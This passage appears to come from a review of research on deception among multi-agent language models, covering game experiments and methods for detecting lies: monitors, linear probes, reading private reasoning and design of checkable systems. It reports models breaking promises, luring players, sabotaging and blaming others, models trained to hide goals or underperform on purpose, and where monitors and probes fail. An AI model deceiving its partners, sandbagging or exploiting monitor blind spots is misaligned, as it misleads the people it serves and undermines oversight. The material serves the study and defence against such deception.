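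What other players know also matters. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew the location of the death room, which made silence more suspicious. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal only raised the stakes for the victim, and it had a clear effect on just one model. By contrast, Seyedin and colleagues found that telling agents whether their opponents were people or AI systems made little difference to how much they cooperated.

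### Are mistakes counted as lies?

A high rate of broken promises may mean only that a model ignores what it supposedly promised. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* makes it possible to calculate how often this would happen, because the researchers tested each possible announcement equally often. A model that took no notice of its own announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two actions. In the three games with six actions, it would break it five times in six. The average across all six games is

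½ × (1/2 + 5/6) = 2/3, or 66.7%.

GPT-5-mini's overall rate was exactly 66.7%, and the nine models averaged 56.6%. Many models therefore seem to have given little weight to an announcement they had not written, which fits the finding that they rarely mentioned it. For the same reason, the 56.6% average is a poor estimate of how often models would break their own promises.

Communication problems can also resemble deception. *Four Bridges* runs in real time, so a slow model has fewer chances to send a warning, and overlong messages lose their endings. Casey and colleagues therefore classified each game twice, once from what the informed agent wrote and once from what the others received. The two classifications differed in only 13 of 392 games. Confusion about the rooms is also unlikely to explain most of the luring, because luring caused by confusion would not have become much less common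 when the other players learned that somebody knew the answer.

The same model also behaves very differently from one game to another, which random mistakes cannot easily explain. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the game where the lowest effort determined everyone's reward. An agent in that game gains nothing by misleading the others about its effort. Claude broke 62% of its announcements in the game where the group needed a volunteer and each agent was better off if somebody else stepped forward.

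## Detecting deception among several AI agents

The researchers discussed in the previous section could usually read everything their agents wrote, including messages and reasoning that the other agents never saw. People who rely on such agents may see much less, particularly if several companies run the agents. How much deception an observer can detect depends on what it can see and how many false alarms it can tolerate.

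### What each observer can see

The table compares four observers who might discover a private deception, such as Austria promising the same army to both Italy and Russia in *Diplomacy*. A monitor is a person or program that reads agents' messages, actions or internal states to find deception.

| Observer | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One participant with its own messages | Promises to it that visible actions break; claims that conflict with what it knows; offers that look too good to be true | What the speaker told others; whether the speaker planned to break a promise |
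| Participants who pool their messages | Contradictory claims and duplicate promises within the group | A lie that all of them heard; a fact that none of them heard; messages to outsiders |
| A monitor with all messages and actions | Contradictions that recipients keep to themselves; side deals; warnings that reached only some players; a habit of favouring some partners | Whether the speaker meant to deceive; signals hidden in innocent messages; false claims about facts the monitor cannot check |
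| A monitor that also reads private reasoning or internal states | Plans to deceive that an agent writes down; signs that an agent does not believe its own statement | Plans that leave no readable trace; many misleading truths; anything inside an agent whose developer refuses access |

Even a monitor that sees both of Austria's promises needs evidence of Austria's reasoning to tell whether Austria planned to break one or lost track of them.

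With complete records, a monitor can test for double-dealing across many promises. Suppose an agent makes 20 promises to B and 20 to C, and keeps 18 of those to B but only 6 of those to C. If the recipient made no difference to which 24 promises it kept, a split at least this favourable to B would occur about once in 8,000 cases. Neither recipient could detect the pattern alone, because B would see only a reliable agent and C only an unreliable one. The monitor still has to compare similar promises, because those to C may have been harder to keep.

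### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, and a detector catches 80% of the lies but also flags 10% of the honest messages. It flags 40 lies and 95 honest messages, so only about 30% of its 135 alarms are correct.

In general, let r be the share of messages that are lies, c the share of lies that the detector catches and f the share of honest messages that it flags. Then

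share of alarms that are correct = rc ÷ [rc + (1 − r)f].

| Lies per 1,000 messages | Lies caught | Honest messages flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 1% | 29% |

A rate of 50 lies per 1,000 messages is realistic for human players. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 12 *Diplomacy* games that Peskov and colleagues published in 2020. The players in those games marked 842 of their 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies.

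A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates and reviews the 135 alarms, it flags 32 lies and 9.5 honest messages on average, so 77% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, only 64% of all the lies get flagged by both detectors. The calculation also assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes, and they would do worse if both misread the same ambiguous phrase.

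Searching for contradictions between an agent's conversations creates more opportunities for false alarms, because the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of conversations. An agent that negotiates with 20 buyers has 190 pairs of conversations. If 1% of an honest agent's pairs look contradictory, the monitor raises an average of 1.9 false alarms about each honest agent with 20 buyers.

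### Clues in the wording

Early research on deception in *Diplomacy* looked for clues in players' language. Niculae and colleagues found in 2015 that this language changes before one player betrays another. Peskov and colleagues later studied individual lies, using the players' own labels. Their detector, a neural network, used the conversation and the players' relative power. According to the results table in *Should I Trust You?*, it detected 17% of the lies, and 26% of the statements it flagged were lies, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 10%.

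Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, could detect lies directly from the message, the state of the board and the moves that Cicero, Meta's *Diplomacy* program, expected the sender to make. The model flagged 45.5% of the test messages and caught 55% of the lies, but only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies. Since 8% of all test messages were lies, flagging messages at random would have been almost as accurate. The model often treated a difference between the proposed moves and Cicero's prediction as a sign of deception, although a player may have several reasonable moves.

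A larger model would probably interpret the game better, but the words alone may still contain no sign of deception, because an honest ally and a traitor can both write "I will support your army".

### Judging an offer by what it is worth

Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore examined who would gain if a promise turned out to be false. Cicero had learned through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to estimate each player's prospects after any combination of moves. The researchers used these estimates to compare moves that the players might make, which is why they call the method counterfactual reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

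1. A program translates a message into the moves that the sender promises and the moves that it asks the recipient to make.
2. Cicero estimates both players' prospects if the recipient accepts or refuses, and if the sender keeps or breaks the promise.
3. The method calculates three differences from these estimates.
4. A classifier combines the differences with the wording of the message and decides whether to flag it.

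Let u_R be the recipient's prospects and u_S the sender's. The three differences are:

- bait = u_R(accept, keep) − u_R(refuse, keep)
- switch = u_R(accept, keep) − u_R(accept, break)
- edge = u_S(accept, break) − u_S(refuse, break)

The bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer, and the switch is what it loses if the sender then breaks the promise. The edge is what a sender who plans to break the promise gains when the recipient accepts.

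In the ticket example, B gains 1 if it pays and receives the ticket, and loses 2 if it pays and receives nothing, so the bait is 1 and the switch is 3. The edge is 2, because a dishonest seller gains B's payment. But an honest seller's offer produces the same three numbers, because they measure how tempting a betrayal would be, not whether the seller intends one.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies.

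| Detector | Lies caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama judging messages directly | 55% | 10% |
| Llama comparing promised moves with predicted ones | 7% | 15% |
| Value of the offer and wording | 24% | 95% |
| Value of the offer and wording, with translation errors corrected by hand | 30% | 96% |

The combined method raised only 20 alarms, of which 19 were correct. The one false alarm concerned a message in which Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that the program could translate into moves. This method has difficulty with false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information because they may not propose a move.

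The method flagged 1.4% of messages in a much larger collection of games from Meta, and human reviewers confirmed 73% of the flagged messages as lies. The reviewers compared promises with final orders, so they may have counted some honest changes of plan as lies. Nobody had labelled all the lies in these games, so the share the method caught is unknown.

A participant could use this method with only its own messages and the board. The method does not use what the sender told anyone else, so it cannot detect that the sender made the same promise to another player. It also needs a program that can estimate what each outcome is worth to both sides, which few real negotiations have. Wongkamjan and colleagues propose using an alarm to make the recipient stop and think before accepting. This is a sensible use for a warning based on temptation, but such a warning would be weak grounds for punishing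 the sender.

### Accusations by other agents

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents identify deceivers among themselves, using 12 language models in a five-player game. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Defectors know everyone's role, while cooperators know only their own. The players choose cards that help or sabotage the mission, see which cards the group played but not who played them, and discuss the results. The cooperators then decide by majority vote whom to accuse.

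The game is designed so that sabotage cards are ambiguous evidence of betrayal. Even if five cooperators play as well as they can, bad draws give them about a 9% chance of playing three sabotage cards, which can be enough to earn a lone defector the bonus. A cooperator who treats every sabotage card as proof of betrayal will therefore accuse honest players.

Olson and colleagues adjusted their scores for the difficulty of finding a defector. If one of the other four players is a defector, a correct accusation scores 4, a false one −1.25 and no accusation 0.5. Accusing someone at random would average about 0.06. The models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7 across all games, so they did better than guessing, but these scores don't measure the percentage of accusations that were correct. With one defector, accusing someone has a higher expected score than staying silent whenever the accuser is more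 than one-third sure. That would be a poor standard for excluding an agent from a real system.

Models that were better at accusing also tended to be better at sabotage. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accusation score, yet chose to be a defector in about 80% of cases. A capable model may therefore help identify defectors but still be dangerous to include in the group. LieCraft reduces this problem by ignoring defectors' votes, but a real group would not know whose votes to ignore. Defectors can also influence cooperators' votes by blaming someone else. Blaming others accounted for half of the successful deceptive speech by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most effective defector.

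Looking only for false statements would miss most of this behaviour. GPT-4o classified the models' deceptive speech, and outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of it for any model. Most models relied mainly on influence, steering the discussion without stating a clear falsehood. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that Milkowski and Weninger found a similar pattern in *Among Us*. It calls this pattern "equivocation", apparently in the everyday sense of evasive wording.

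LieCraft's players discuss the mission as a group, so the experiment does not show whether agents can detect a player who sends different private messages to different players. The recipients would first have to tell each other what they had heard, and a defector could lie about that too.

### Reading internal states

A monitor with access to a model's internal states can check for deception without relying on what the model says. These states are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognise patterns in these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Researchers train it on examples they have labelled honest or dishonest, then choose a score above which it raises an alarm.

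Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used linear probes on Microsoft's Phi-4 model in a version of the game *Among Us* where two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being identified. They trained a probe on activations from the middle of the model, using contrasting examples from outside the game, and then applied it to the players' actions and statements.

The probe reached an AUC (area under the curve, also known as AUROC) of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

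However, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that the deception label was closely correlated with being an impostor. Each player knows its role, so the probe may have detected that a player was an impostor rather than that a particular message was deceptive. Detecting impostors would still help the crewmates, but a double-dealer in a negotiation has no such role. It may be honest with B and deceive C a minute later, so a monitor would have to distinguish the honest message from the deceptive one.

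A high AUC is also a poor guide to the number of false alarms, which depends on where researchers set the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-examined a well-known study in which linear probes reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest statements. After they corrected an error in how the threshold was set, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

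### Do probes work in new settings?

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared four detectors on two kinds of lies. In one test, they instructed 31 models to lie about facts the models knew. In the other, they trained models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They checked the models' private reasoning for signs that the models knew the truth, because a model trained to make a false statement may believe it.

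The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, where guessing gives 0.5. For two kinds of probe and a method based on the probabilities of the model's answers, median accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. Instructed lies are much easier to collect, but they were a poor guide to how well these methods would detect trained lies.

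In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with more varied training data. Their dataset contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including games, situations that pressure a model to lie, and agents' false reports about their own actions. Most of the lies contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so researchers can identify them without knowing what a particular model believes.

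In the main test, single agents received an ordinary computing task and instructions to complete a hidden task as well. After each step, the monitor asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the agent's answer and compared the probe's scores for the two. This can turn a concealed action into a false statement that the probe can detect, even if the agent has said nothing about the action.

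The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' visible behaviour. The difference was larger when the researchers allowed each detector to flag 1% of harmless steps. At that rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a monitor running Kimi K3, another language model. But the researchers set the detectors' thresholds using the test data, so a monitor in a new setting might raise more false alarms, which they acknowledge may be a problem in practice.

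Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. For that last model, the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have believed it had this goal when the researchers asked without one.

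Better training data may not explain all of the improvement. Simply comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it had been truthful gave a median AUC of 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 for one of the best probes. The researchers also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's private reasoning and the honest denials that the monitor did not flag, which may have made the test easier.

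The researchers trained one of these models to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, while treating free users normally. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the denials to free users who asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user. Monitoring an agent in one conversation may therefore reveal little about how it treats someone in another.

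These probes are meant to detect statements that the model internally represents as false, not true statements that mislead. In a negotiation, a monitor might uncover a duplicate promise by asking an agent whether it had promised the same thing to anyone else, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test such questions. The monitor would also need access to the model's internal states, which a competitor is unlikely to provide.

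### Reading private reasoning

Unlike a probe's score, private reasoning can show what an agent plans to do and whom it wants to mislead. In one example from Cooney and colleagues, a model reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, then told the user it had no information about their gender. A model that didn't know the user's gender could have truthfully given the same answer, so the reply alone would not have exposed the lie.

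In Cooney and colleagues' second test, a language model that read this reasoning was the most accurate detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But they had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, which favoured this detector. A detector with this accuracy can still raise many false alarms. If it catches 82% of lies and wrongly flags 18% of honest statements, and 50 of every 1,000 statements are lies, only 19% of its alarms are correct.

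The method also depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this dependence fragile because developers have accidentally influenced models' reasoning during training, and because models can do more without writing any reasoning down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, which means roughly that reading it was a less dependable way to find out what the model was doing.

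### What different monitors missed

*The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis (Shi, 2026), combines the promise-breaking experiments and the resource-gathering simulation from the previous section. Its conclusion lists three kinds of monitoring that each missed a different problem, and an earlier chapter adds a fourth, which classified messages.

| What the monitor examined | What it missed |
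|---|---|
| Explanations of an action | Broken promises that the model did not mention |
| Agents' ratings of how much they trusted one another | Exploitation by agents whose announcements had become consistent |
| Private plans | False claims that an agent made up only when writing a message |
| Messages | Planned silence |

The trust ratings were particularly misleading in the restaurant game. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, its trust in them rose from 2.08 to 3.27 on a five-point scale, even though they kept earning much more than it did. In groups of Claude and GPT agents, trust rose to about 4 as their announcements became honest, but everyone still ordered the expensive meal.

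In the simulation, a monitor that compared plans, messages and observations could find both the unplanned false claims and the planned silence. It would still have to interpret the plans. A simple search for suspicious words did this with about 94% false positives, and a language model acting as judge reduced that to less than 5%.

Shi concludes that the most reliable way to detect deception is to compare agents' behaviour with something outside their own accounts, such as their earlier commitments or what they had observed. This conclusion is partly built into the experiments, because Shi used the same comparisons to decide what counted as deception. The comparisons also work only after an agent has acted, and they cannot distinguish a lie from an honest change of plan without further evidence.

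### Designing systems that are easier to check

Designers can make deception easier to detect by choosing who can talk to whom and what records the agents leave. They can require important commitments to be public, which would expose a seller that promised the same ticket to two buyers. A speaker who would mislead each listener in private may also be honest when addressing them together. But some speakers are honest only in private, and public commitments can reveal plans to rivals. Language models also break public promises, so someone still has to check their actions.

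A narrower rule could keep more information confidential. For example, a seller might have to record every ticket they promise in a shared register that shows only whether the ticket is still available. A buyer could then spot a duplicate promise without learning the other buyer's name or price. Such a register works for promises about a particular ticket, army or payment, but would be less useful for a vague promise of friendship.

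Complete logs can reveal more, including side deals and agents that warn one partner but not another. Logs without private messages would reveal much less. In Shi's simulation, 28% to 44% of private messages were deceptive, depending on the agents' goals, compared with 16% to 25% of public ones. These rates come from only 87 to 231 private messages per condition. They may also be too high, because an agent that passed on true information from someone else was counted as having made it up.

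The operator of a complete log would see much legitimately confidential information. A buyer's agent may tell its client the highest price it would pay, and a mediator may hear compromises that neither side is ready to offer openly. If the operator also takes part in the market, it could exploit this information as a dishonest auctioneer could. Agents that know about the log may also communicate outside it or hide signals in punctuation.

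One compromise is to encrypt the messages and open them only in a dispute. The agents could deposit sealed commitments to their messages so that nobody can alter them later. This keeps routine bargaining private, but recipients who suspect nothing will not ask to open the records, and a monitor cannot look for patterns across conversations before harm occurs.

Signed messages let recipients show others evidence of what a sender wrote without needing a central log, but recipients can also use an honest offer against its sender. For example, a buyer could show one supplier's confidential price to another to get a discount, so suppliers may become less willing to make tentative offers.

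Designers could require signatures only for firm commitments and let agents discuss tentative proposals without them. Recipients would know which statements they could later prove to others that the sender had made, and negotiators could still explore a compromise without committing themselves. A deceptive agent could make its false promises in the unsigned discussion, so recipients would be wise to wait for a signature before giving anything in return.
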